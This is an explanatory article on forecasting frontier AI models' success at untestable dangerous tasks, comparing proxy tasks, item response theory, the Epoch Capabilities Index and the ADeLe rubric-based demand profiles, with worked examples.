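# Predicting whether a frontier AI model would succeed at dangerous tasks that cannot be tested

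## Why forecast success at a dangerous task instead of testing it?

Before the release of a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), developers and government institutes try to find out whether it could help someone do serious harm. They can test most abilities by giving the model a task and looking at the result. They cannot run a dangerous task in full, however, because completing it would cause or enable serious harm. Researchers have therefore proposed forecasting the result from the model's performance on safe tasks.

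Public safety depends partly on these assessments. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities that followed a meeting with participants from 13 countries, notes that laws and company commitments already require them and that they determine whether systems costing billions of dollars go into use.

### Which tasks nobody can run

Completing some tasks is itself harmful. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of developing a biological weapon, carrying out a sophisticated cyberattack and designing a misinformation campaign. If a model passed a test of the first task, the evaluators would have a biological weapon.

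Testing may also be illegal, even if no one builds a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that researchers who study AI assistance in weapons development, or merely publish their findings, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. The findings can also be hazardous, since a detailed account of what worked could help someone build a weapon.

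Other tasks need something that evaluators should not use, such as a dangerous pathogen or the live network of an organisation that has not agreed to be attacked. Using a harmless microbe or a replica network instead removes the danger, but it may also remove part of what made the task hard, for instance defenders who notice the intrusion and respond.

A forecast about a dangerous task can be fully checked only if the harm occurs. Forecasts about tasks that are merely expensive, closed to outsiders or not yet in existence can eventually be compared with what happened. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) explains that it is hard to test whether AI can do AI research because realistic experiments use a lot of computing power and the most important work happens inside companies, where outsiders cannot see it. Money and access would solve both problems. Tasks that do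 not exist yet, such as the office work of five years from now, will become testable when they arrive.

### What evaluators do now

The simplest approach is to ask the model questions about the subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions on chemical weapons for which the model Beam picked the reference answer. The report notes that the test covers knowledge relevant to chemical threats, and that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability. A chemist who knows the textbook can still fail in the lab. A low score is only partly reassuring, because a model with a search tool can look up what it does not know.

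A proxy task, a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one, comes closer to the real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions synthesising pharmaceuticals and culturing low-risk bacteria. It is hard to know how much a good result on a proxy implies about the dangerous task, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that proxy results do not always predict real-world outcomes, especially when people and models work together. They suggest measuring how similar tasks are along several dimensions, then checking that a proxy predicts results on similar, testable tasks before using it to predict results on the dangerous one. Their example of a passing mark is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results that were not used to fit the prediction. This is a modest threshold, since a proxy could meet it and still leave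 most of the variation unexplained.

Evaluators can also test parts of a task. Singapore AISI cites research in which frontier models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology laboratory protocols. But a protocol is only one step among many, and it is hard to predict success at a whole task from success at its steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the attempt, the model completes the task about 35% of the time. If the model can notice a failed step and repeat it, its success rate could be far higher.

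Developers can also use expert judgement. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Google asked specialists to judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But experts disagree widely about how much AI adds to biological risk. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists structured techniques for judging risks that have not yet occurred, including the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Such techniques make the judgements more orderly but add no new observations of the model. Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without a model, do add observations, but they too have to rely on proxy tasks for the most dangerous subjects.

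All of these methods share a weakness. As Singapore AISI states, the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Several developers now report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of biological misuse risk. "Not ruled out" could describe a model with a 2% chance of completing the task or one with an 80% chance, and a regulator would presumably want to treat those two differently. A sufficiently accurate numerical forecast would let the regulator tell them apart.

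### Why an average score does not forecast a new task

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) explain why a model's existing score does not work as a forecast. Their paper introduces ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a set of test questions, each rated for what it requires.

In the preprint of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 79.8% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school mathematics contest. They point out that predicting success on a single problem from this average gives the same 79.8% for every problem, even when one is known to be very easy and another very difficult. If the model solves nearly all the easy problems and almost none of the hardest, 79.8%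 is too low for the easy ones and too high for the hardest.

The problem is worse outside the contest. A smaller model in the same family scored 90.5% on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and 13.3% on another, although their creators described both as tests of mathematical reasoning. An average score depends on the questions as much as on the model. Zhou and colleagues show this with Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 62% of a set of nearly 3,800 questions correctly. Adding many copies of the set's 699 hardest questions would have lowered the score to below 40% without any change to the model. A dangerous task is not a random draw from any benchmark, so no particular benchmark's average would be the right one to quote.

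### Comparing abilities with demands

The proposal is to measure the model and the task separately and then compare them. Evaluators run the model on many safe questions to build its ability profile, a list of its estimated levels in areas such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. They also build a demand profile for the dangerous task by rating the level of each ability it requires. They rate a description of the task against rubrics, which are written descriptions of each level, so nobody has to attempt the task. In a toy case from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The forecast is failure because the second ability is two levels too low. Item response theory, an older technique from educational testing, instead infers ability and difficulty from patterns of right and wrong answers, so somebody must have attempted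 the question first. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on ordinary exam and benchmark questions, not on dangerous tasks, so applying it to dangerous tasks is an extrapolation.

In the supplement to their paper, Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability as the level of demand at which it has a 0.5 chance of being correct. A model with an ability of 4.3 will therefore fail some tasks at level 3 and pass some at level 5. This matters for safety because a model can still succeed at a dangerous task above its ability, especially if the user can try repeatedly. A one-in-five chance of success per attempt becomes a chance of about 89% over ten independent attempts, provided that failures have little consequence and the user can tell when an attempt has worked.

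Ability also differs from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. A model that refuses every request about pathogens has a low propensity to help with them, but no one can tell from the refusals whether it could. Both ability and propensity affect the likelihood of harm, though propensity is easier for an outsider to change. Singapore AISI reports a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems. The forecasts discussed here estimate ability, meaning whether a model would succeed if it tried. They don't cover whether anyone will ask or whether the model will comply.

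### How to score a forecast

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates a model's chance of success on an item (a single question or task instance) before the model attempts it. Zhou and colleagues evaluate assessors on two metrics, and an assessor can do well on one but badly on the other.

The first number, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well the forecasts rank the items. It is the chance that a randomly chosen item the model got right had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen item it got wrong, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration error measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the model's actual success rates. Researchers sort the forecasts into bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and find the gap in each band between the average forecast and the share of items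 the model got right. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each band.

Take ten invented items, of which the model solves six:

| Forecasts in the band | Results | Average forecast | Actual success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38, 0.36, 0.34, 0.32 | four successes | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | success, failure, success | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
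| 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 | three failures | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Six successes and four failures make 24 possible pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher forecast in all but one, where the success was forecast at 0.22 and the failure at 0.24. AUROC is therefore 23/24, or about 0.96, which is excellent, but the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.06, or about 0.41, which is very poor. Every forecast is below 0.4, so anyone who took them at face value would have expected the model to fail every item.

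For a dangerous task, underestimating the model is the worse error. Zhou and colleagues say that underestimating a model's abilities is a problem for regulators, especially where safety is concerned. An assessor can also be well calibrated but unable to distinguish the items a model will solve from those it won't. An assessor that gave all ten items a 0.6 chance of success would have a calibration error of zero, because the model solved six of them, but an AUROC of 0.5, because every item got the same score. Using a benchmark's average score as the forecast for each of its questions has the same defect.

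Both numbers make an assessor look better than it is if researchers compute them on the same results they used to fit it, so researchers hold some results back. The least strict test holds back random items, so the assessor has still seen plenty of questions of the same type. A stricter test uses a held-out task, which leaves out every item of one type. For example, the LSAT, the American law school admission test, is one of the 20 benchmarks in ADeLe and has three tasks: analytical reasoning, logical reasoning and reading comprehension. If researchers hold out reading comprehension, the assessor must forecast results on it after seeing only the other two LSAT tasks and the other benchmarks. A third test uses a held-out benchmark, which leaves the whole LSAT out of the fitting. This test is the closest of the three to forecasting a dangerous task, because a dangerous task lies outside every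 benchmark. ADeLe's forecasts were least accurate on this test.

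## How does item response theory measure ability, and what does it lack for a new task?

If two students sit different exams and one exam is harder, their percentages don't show which student is stronger. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, developed item response theory for this problem. They estimate a difficulty for every question and an ability for every student, and place both on one scale. AI researchers now treat language models as the students and benchmark questions as the exam questions.

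### The two-parameter model

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply the theory to 192 language models. Most of their items test how models respond to harmful requests, but the mathematics is the same for exam questions. They use the two-parameter model:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the chance that the model answers the item correctly, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply P changes with θ − b. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into a probability. It maps zero to 0.5, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0.

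A model with θ = 1 has an 82% chance of success on an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, because a(θ − b) is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. If the item's difficulty b is 2 instead, a(θ − b) is −1.5 and the chance falls to 18%. If b is 1, ability equals difficulty and the chance is 50% whatever the discrimination. The table shows the same model's chances on items with other discriminations.

| Item discrimination | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
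|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| a = 1.5 | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| a = 3 | 95% | 50% | 5% |

An item with low discrimination provides little information about ability. For instance, its wording may be ambiguous, so strong models get it wrong almost as often as weak ones.

A simpler version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. Two AI models that answer the same number of items correctly on the same test therefore get the same ability estimate, whichever items they solved. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the assumption of equal discrimination and rejected it on all eight of their benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the discriminations differed by a factor of about ten.

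The three-parameter model adds a floor for guessing, c, so that P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)). On a question with four options, c might be 0.25, which would raise the 18% above to 39%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding the floor improved the fit on only one benchmark, probably because their models wrote free answers instead of choosing from options. The floor matters more when evaluators use multiple-choice questions to estimate an ability that a long practical task requires. Without it, they would count lucky guesses as ability, and a model can't complete such a task by guessing.

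### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Researchers estimate the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together from a table that has a row for each model and a column for each item, with a 1 for every right answer and a 0 for every wrong one. They search for the values that make this table most probable.

For example, suppose a model solves an item of difficulty b = 0 and fails one of difficulty b = 2, and both items have a discrimination of 1.5. If the model's ability is 1, the probability of these two results is 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67. If its ability is 0 or 2, the probability is 0.48. The best estimate is therefore 1.

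In a real analysis, the difficulties are unknown too. An item counts as difficult if only strong models solve it, and a model counts as strong if it solves difficult items. This is circular, but the values can still be estimated because there are far more answers than values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to about 970,000 answers (192 models on 5,067 items) and fewer than 12,000 values to estimate.

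The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so researchers have to set them by convention. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty, for example, leaves each θ − b unchanged, so the forecasts stay the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which makes θ = 1 roughly one standard deviation above the average model in their collection. An ability of 1 in another analysis could mean something quite different.

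The method also fails on items that every model gets wrong. The table then shows only that the item is too hard for the strongest model, and the estimated difficulty grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped the items on which all models had the same result. This limitation matters for safety because the hardest tasks are often the ones of most interest. Even after models have attempted such a task, it may have no usable difficulty estimate until one of them succeeds.

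### A task that no model has attempted

A new item has no column in the table, so every value of its difficulty b fits the data equally well. For the model with θ = 1, and a = 1.5 as before, a difficulty of −1 would mean a 95% chance of success and a difficulty of 3 would mean 5%. Zhou and colleagues point out in their preprint that item response theory cannot predict performance on items that researchers did not characterise during estimation.

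Exam boards measure the difficulty of new questions with field tests, in which students attempt the questions before they count towards a grade. Field tests are expensive, and *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have long tried to predict difficulty from features of the text instead. A dangerous task cannot be field-tested, regardless of cost.

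*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested whether language models could estimate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing exam by reading them. The best result, from GPT-4.1, was a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.578. This measure of agreement is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it counts large misjudgements more heavily than small ones. All the language models had trouble recognising hard items, and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were for the students. The study covers exam questions and human test-takers, so it doesn't show how well a language model would judge the difficulty of a laboratory procedure. But it does suggest that an overall impression of difficulty is a weak substitute for data.

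### Predicting difficulty from features

Gerhard Fischer, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, proposed a more systematic repair in 1973 and later described it in a chapter, *The Linear Logistic Test Model* (1995). His model extends the Rasch model. Difficulty is no longer a separate unknown for each item but a weighted sum of the item's features:

b = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + k

Here q₁ and q₂ are the item's scores on two features, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and k is a constant. There can be more than two features. Suppose q₁ is the number of reasoning steps in a task and q₂ is the level of specialist knowledge it requires, and a new task scores 4 and 3. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and a constant of −3, its difficulty is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 − 3 = 0.4. If a = 1, a model with θ = 1 has a(θ − b) = 0.6, which gives it a 65% chance of success.

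The weights come from items that AI models have already attempted. If an extra reasoning step makes these items 0.4 harder on average when the required knowledge stays the same, the weight for steps is 0.4. For the new task, someone only has to count the steps and rate the required knowledge from a description. The statistical model would also have fewer unknowns to estimate, with two weights and a constant replacing 5,067 separate difficulties for 5,067 items.

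This fills the gap in principle, but the forecast is only as good as the list of features. Two tasks with the same feature scores get the same predicted difficulty, even if one also requires something that nobody thought to score. Suppose an unscored feature makes the true difficulty of the task above 1.4 instead of the predicted 0.4. The model's chance of success is then 40%, not the forecast 65%. If the true difficulty is −0.6, the chance is 83%. Evaluators can measure such errors on safe tasks by comparing predicted difficulties with observed ones, but not on the dangerous task, which may well have features that the safe tasks lack.

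A weighted sum may also be inaccurate outside the range of the data. If none of the safe items has more than five steps, the formula still assigns a difficulty to a fifty-step task by assuming that the fiftieth step adds as much difficulty as the fifth. Researchers cannot test that assumption with the safe items.

Fischer's model also assumes that each AI model has a single ability. With the weights above, a task that scores 1 for steps and 5 for knowledge has a difficulty of 0.4, the same as the task that scores 4 and 3. The forecast is therefore 65% for both, even for a model that reasons well but knows little about the subject, although that model would presumably do much worse on the task that scores 5 for knowledge. ADeLe's rubric scales also assign feature scores to tasks, but Zhou and colleagues estimate a separate ability for each feature. Psychometricians have developed relatives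 of Fischer's model that estimate several abilities per test-taker, but researchers had not applied most of them to AI when Zhou and colleagues wrote their preprint in 2025.

### Estimates that depend on the other models

Researchers estimate the weights in Fischer's model, like ordinary difficulties and discriminations, from a particular collection of AI models. This is another weakness, because the values can change when the collection does. Zhou and colleagues call such estimates population-dependent.

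Item response theory was designed so that estimates of item difficulty would not depend on who takes the test. If the formula is correct, a weaker group of students fails more items, but the items' estimated difficulties change only in the zero point and unit of the scale. However, the two-parameter formula also implies that a model with higher ability does better on every item, and *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that real models differ systematically in which items favour them.

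For example, suppose that two of ten older models solve a long multiplication and six correctly answer a question about medieval history. Of ten newer models trained to reason at length, nine solve the multiplication and six answer the history question. The multiplication is harder than the history question for the older models but easier for the newer ones, and changing the scale's zero or unit cannot reverse the order of two items. If researchers estimated a weight for arithmetic from the older models, it would be badly wrong for the newer ones.

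#### One ability or three?

Researchers trying to count the abilities of language models have run into this problem. They usually use factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between tests. If models that do well on one test also tend to do well on another, an underlying ability, called a factor, may explain both results.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The factors accounted for 82% of the variation between models, though they warned that the sample was small and the statistical fit somewhat poor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one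 general factor. They also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, so the two studies conflict slightly less than their main results suggest.

Zhou and colleagues think the most likely reason the two teams disagree is that they sampled different models. But the teams also used different tests. Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor rested on tasks that directly measured next-word prediction. Ilić and Gignac had no such tasks, so they could not have found that factor. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac also chose their 591 models from 3,862 on a public leaderboard partly by subjective criteria. That choice seems to have mattered little, since they got very similar results when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models.

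Isolating the effect of the models requires keeping the tests fixed, as Krakauer (2026) did with four benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, a single component explained 92% of the variation in scores. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason before answering, it explained only 64%. Population dependence would produce this pattern, but four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer acknowledges. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and again found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation.

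#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known shared scale for AI models is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses the two-parameter formula with whole benchmarks in place of single items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which covered only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to place the rest on the same scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59 benchmarks and gives index values for 264 models.

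Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchors stop the scale as a whole from drifting, but every other model can still move relative to them. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's value may shift slightly when new models or benchmarks are added, even if nobody has retested it.

The mix of benchmarks also affects the index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count roughly twice, although the questions and answers would be the same. They also think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them so far. Overestimating difficulty leads to forecasts that underestimate the models.

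A single number also doesn't show where a model is specialised. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may have a low index value even if it is very capable in its field. This is a serious drawback for dangerous tasks, because a model trained mainly on biology could look unremarkable on the index.

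#### BenchMIRT

In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a multidimensional form of item response theory in which each model has several abilities and each question can depend on any of them. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without indicating what each benchmark was supposed to measure. Ai2 found two main dimensions, which it identified as safety and general reasoning, and found the same two whenever it repeated the analysis.

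This shows that the result doesn't depend on chance variation in the fitting. It could still depend on the models or the benchmarks. The benchmarks may well explain it, since Ai2 chose six that measure general reasoning and ten from a safety suite, and the analysis produced a reasoning dimension and a safety dimension. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used other models and a partly different set of eight safety benchmarks, and they needed three factors for safety alone.

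The names of the dimensions can also mislead. Ai2 included WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and found that models with stronger general reasoning scored lower on it. This is because Ai2's scoring treats a refusal or a failure to supply the knowledge as the desired response. The model that knows the most may therefore get a low score on this version of the test.

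#### How serious is the objection?

The ADeLe Team, the group behind the rubric method, argues in a position paper that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is very stable over time and psychologists have spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests. Neither condition holds for AI, because developers release new kinds of models every few months and the available benchmarks lean towards subjects such as mathematics and reasoning.

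The team also points out that the analysis cannot detect an ability that nearly all models have or nearly all lack, because such an ability explains none of the differences between them. The second case is worrying for safety. If every current model failed at some dangerous task because they all lacked the same ability, no factor would correspond to that ability, and an evaluator who relied on the factors would not know to look for it in the next model.

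The ADeLe Team objects to item response theory on similar grounds, calling the Epoch index circular and unstable because its values depend on models and benchmarks that change every few months. For a new task, the circularity matters more than the instability. A difficulty of 2 records how a certain group of models performed on an item, but doesn't specify what the item requires. Without that specification, we cannot place an unattempted task on the scale.

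The extent of the instability is less clear. Epoch AI describes the shifts as slight, and the ADeLe Team gives no figure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide some evidence on individual items. They split their models into two random halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated the discrimination of those items again in the other. On one benchmark, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination. When they added prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values, the figure rose to 68%. Both halves came from the same collection of models, so a new generation of models could well cause larger changes.

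The team also argues, less convincingly, that it is inconsistent to say both that language models have only one to three abilities and that their performance is jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and weak on apparently similar ones. But a factor that accounts for 75% of the variation between models leaves a quarter unexplained, which is enough to allow for individual strengths and weaknesses. Factor analysis summarises how models differ from one another, and few of its users would claim that it lists everything a model can do.

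### What a shared scale is still good for

Item response theory is still useful for safety work. Evaluators can use it to compare models that took different tests and to track progress for longer than any single benchmark allows. GPT-2 and many better models would all score 0% on a very hard mathematics benchmark, while the strongest models all score near 100% on an easy one. On a scale that combines benchmarks, Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

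The scale also predicts some results that were not used to build it. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models with known time horizons and used the rest for validation. The R² for the logarithm of the time horizon was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data for the same comparison. However, this only tests forecasts for held-out models, since other models had already attempted the time-horizon tasks.

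Evaluators can also test a model with far fewer items. An item gives the most information about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, because the result is then hardest to predict. This information equals a²P(1 − P). With a = 1.5, an item that the model has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.56 units of information, about five times as much as one it has a 95% chance of solving. An adaptive test therefore chooses each item to match the ability estimated from the answers so far. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items chosen this way were enough to recover the full score on several of their benchmarks, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%.

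For benchmarks that many models have been tested on, Epoch AI converts an index value back into an expected score. An evaluator could forecast a new model's result on safe proxy tasks the same way before running them, then investigate if the actual result is far from the forecast. The index could also help evaluators decide which new models to examine first, provided they check specialised models separately. Epoch AI's *Overview* mentions separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. A similar index for biology would need results from many models on a range of biology benchmarks.

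## How do rubrics turn a task into a demand profile?

With a rubric, a rater can read a task and score what it requires, even if nobody has attempted it. Item response theory cannot give a difficulty for such a task. Zhou and colleagues released their rubrics, called DeLeAn (short for "demand-level annotation"), with the preprint in March 2025, and the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. They used the rubrics to score the 16,108 questions in ADeLe.

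### The 18 demands

Each rubric covers one kind of demand, and a task's demand profile is the list of its 18 scores.

| Area | Scales |
|---|---|
| Attention | finding target information among distractors |
| Comprehension and expression | verbal comprehension; verbal expression |
| Learning and abstraction | forming new concepts and drawing analogies |
| Metacognition | identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows |
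| Mind modelling | reasoning about what others believe, want and feel |
| Reasoning | logical; quantitative |
| Spatial reasoning | relations between objects and how they interact physically |
| Knowledge | natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday life |
| Extraneous demands | atypicality; volume |

Zhou and colleagues adapted the 11 scales above knowledge from an older list of abilities that draws on research on humans, animals and machines. Researchers had used that list to study AI in the workplace, but recorded only whether a task needed each ability. Zhou and colleagues replaced these yes-or-no judgements with levels and dropped abilities that text tasks do not need, such as auditory processing. They added the knowledge scales because general abilities could not account for expertise in a subject.

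Atypicality and volume make a task harder without requiring more knowledge or better reasoning. Atypicality is how unlikely the task is to have appeared in textbooks, in tests or on the internet, where a model could have memorised the answer. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to finish the task. Ten simple additions, for example, require no more mathematics than one, but they give a model ten chances to make a mistake. Without a volume scale, an evaluator might blame the errors on weak arithmetic.

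Unguessability is a separate percentage, the chance that a guess would be wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options and close to 100% for a good open question. It needs no rubric because a program computes it from the number of choices, according to *ADeLe v1.0*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's website for the project. A dangerous task would presumably be near 100%, since it has no list of options.

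Eighteen scales would be too many if several measured the same thing. On the ADeLe questions, most correlations between the scales are low or moderate, but two exceed 0.8, both involving learning and abstraction. Zhou and colleagues point out that even with a correlation of 0.8, a task can score high on one scale and zero on the other, although ADeLe contains few such tasks.

### What the levels mean

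A score of 0 means the task makes no demand of that kind, 3 means an intermediate demand, and the top category, 5+, covers level 5 and above. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

Zhou and colleagues wanted a 3 on one scale to be comparable with a 3 on another, so they tied the levels to how rare success is among people. For each level l, they imagine drawing many random groups of 10^l people and finding the share in which at least one person solves the item. The preprint defines the item's level as the highest l for which this share is at least 95%, but "highest" must be a slip for "lowest". If nearly every group of 100 people includes someone who can solve the item, then so does nearly every group of 1,000, and there is no highest l.

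If a proportion p of people can solve an item, the chance that a group of n includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.95 gives the smallest proportion for each level:

| Level | Group size | Smallest share of people who can solve the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.003% |

An item that 10% of people can solve is therefore at level 2. This fits the same preprint's rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(l−1) solves an item at level l, which is one in ten at level 2 and one in a hundred at level 3.

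This rule guided the writing of the rubrics, but raters do not apply it. Zhou and colleagues noticed the pattern in education statistics and extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb, but it fits some of them badly. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Most children pass by about age five, but the mind-modelling rubric uses this test as an example of level 4, which should mean about one person in a thousand would pass. A 4 for mind modelling may therefore be much less demanding than a 4 for natural sciences, at least for people. This mismatch undermines the claim that the scales are comparable, though it would not ruin a forecast if models' success still fell steadily as the level rose.

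### From a text to a list of scores

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, as the annotator. They sent it a separate prompt for each question on each scale. The prompt starts with the rubric, which describes the ability and then the six levels, usually with three example tasks per level. The question follows, then an instruction to reason step by step and give a whole number from 0 to 5. A question's scores on all 18 scales form its demand profile. Annotating all of ADeLe produced 289,944 scores.

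The prompt is an instruction to rate the task's level rather than solve it, and it contains no information about how any model performed. Adding new models to the analysis therefore doesn't change the scores, whereas difficulty estimates in item response theory depend on which models are included.

Consider an invented task: "Maria waters her 12 tomato plants every morning and gives each one half a litre. Her neighbour Tom waters his 8 rose bushes every other evening. How many litres does Maria use in a week?" The answer is 42. A rater who followed the rubrics would probably give these scores:

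| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | Two simple multiplications are enough. A level-2 example in the rubric adjusts a recipe from 12 cookies to 18. |
| Identifying relevant information | 2 | The solver must ignore Tom's roses. A level-2 example asks for the cost of the fruit in a shopping basket that also contains bread. |
| Verbal expression | 1 | The answer is a single number. |
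| Mind modelling | 0 | The solver does not need to consider what Maria or Tom thinks. |
| Learning and abstraction | 0 | A familiar procedure solves the task. |

Suppose the task also asks for a tactful note to Tom, who wrongly believes that he uses more water than Maria. Mind modelling would rise to about 3, the level for tasks that involve inferring a specific belief or wish. Verbal expression would rise to 2 or 3, depending on how much the rater thinks the tone matters. Careful raters can disagree, mainly because of borderline choices like this.

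Questions that require expertise have more uneven profiles. GPT-4o rated one ADeLe question, about a 58-year-old man, 5 for applied sciences (which include medicine), 4 for natural sciences, 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for mind modelling. This profile suggests that a model could fail the question for lack of knowledge even if it reasons well.

Profiles can also explain results that look contradictory. The smaller DeepSeek model's score of 13.3% was on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems; it scored 61.8% on the easy part. Zhou and colleagues found that the easy problems mostly required level 3 in logical and quantitative reasoning, while more of the hard ones required level 4. The model's ability lies around these levels, so a small increase in demand caused a large drop in its score. However, they offered this explanation after seeing the scores, and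 explaining scores is easier than predicting them correctly.

### How well do raters agree?

To check the scores, Zhou and colleagues drew 50 questions for each of the 18 scales, 900 in all. Five of the preprint's authors acted as raters, and three of the five scored each question independently. They then met to reach a consensus. If the highest and lowest scores for a question were at least two levels apart, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise the majority decided.

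They measured agreement with the r_WG index, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if raters picked levels at random. Identical ratings score 1, random ratings score about 0, and researchers generally regard 0.7 as good. On a six-level scale, ratings of 3, 3 and 4 score 0.89, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 score 0.66.

| Comparison | Average | Lowest scale | Highest scale |
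|---|---|---|---|
| Between the human raters, before discussion | 0.83 | 0.70 (social sciences) | 0.91 (several scales) |
| Between the human consensus and GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 (applied sciences) | 0.94 (natural sciences, verbal expression) |

These are good results, but GPT-4o could have averaged an index of 0.86 even if it was one level off the consensus on four-fifths of the questions, because two ratings one level apart score 0.83. By definition, one level is a tenfold difference in how many people would succeed.

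High agreement on a scale can also come from easy cases. For natural sciences, the humans and GPT-4o both gave a 0 to 23 of the 50 questions, and it is easy to see when a question needs no natural science. They disagreed more on applied sciences, where GPT-4o gave a higher level to ten of the 22 questions that the humans gave a 0. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a question about the results of fertilisation got a 0 from the humans and a 4 from GPT-4o. The humans presumably counted fertilisation as biology, a natural science, while GPT-4o also counted it as medicine. Many biosecurity tasks would also fall on the boundary between biology and medicine.

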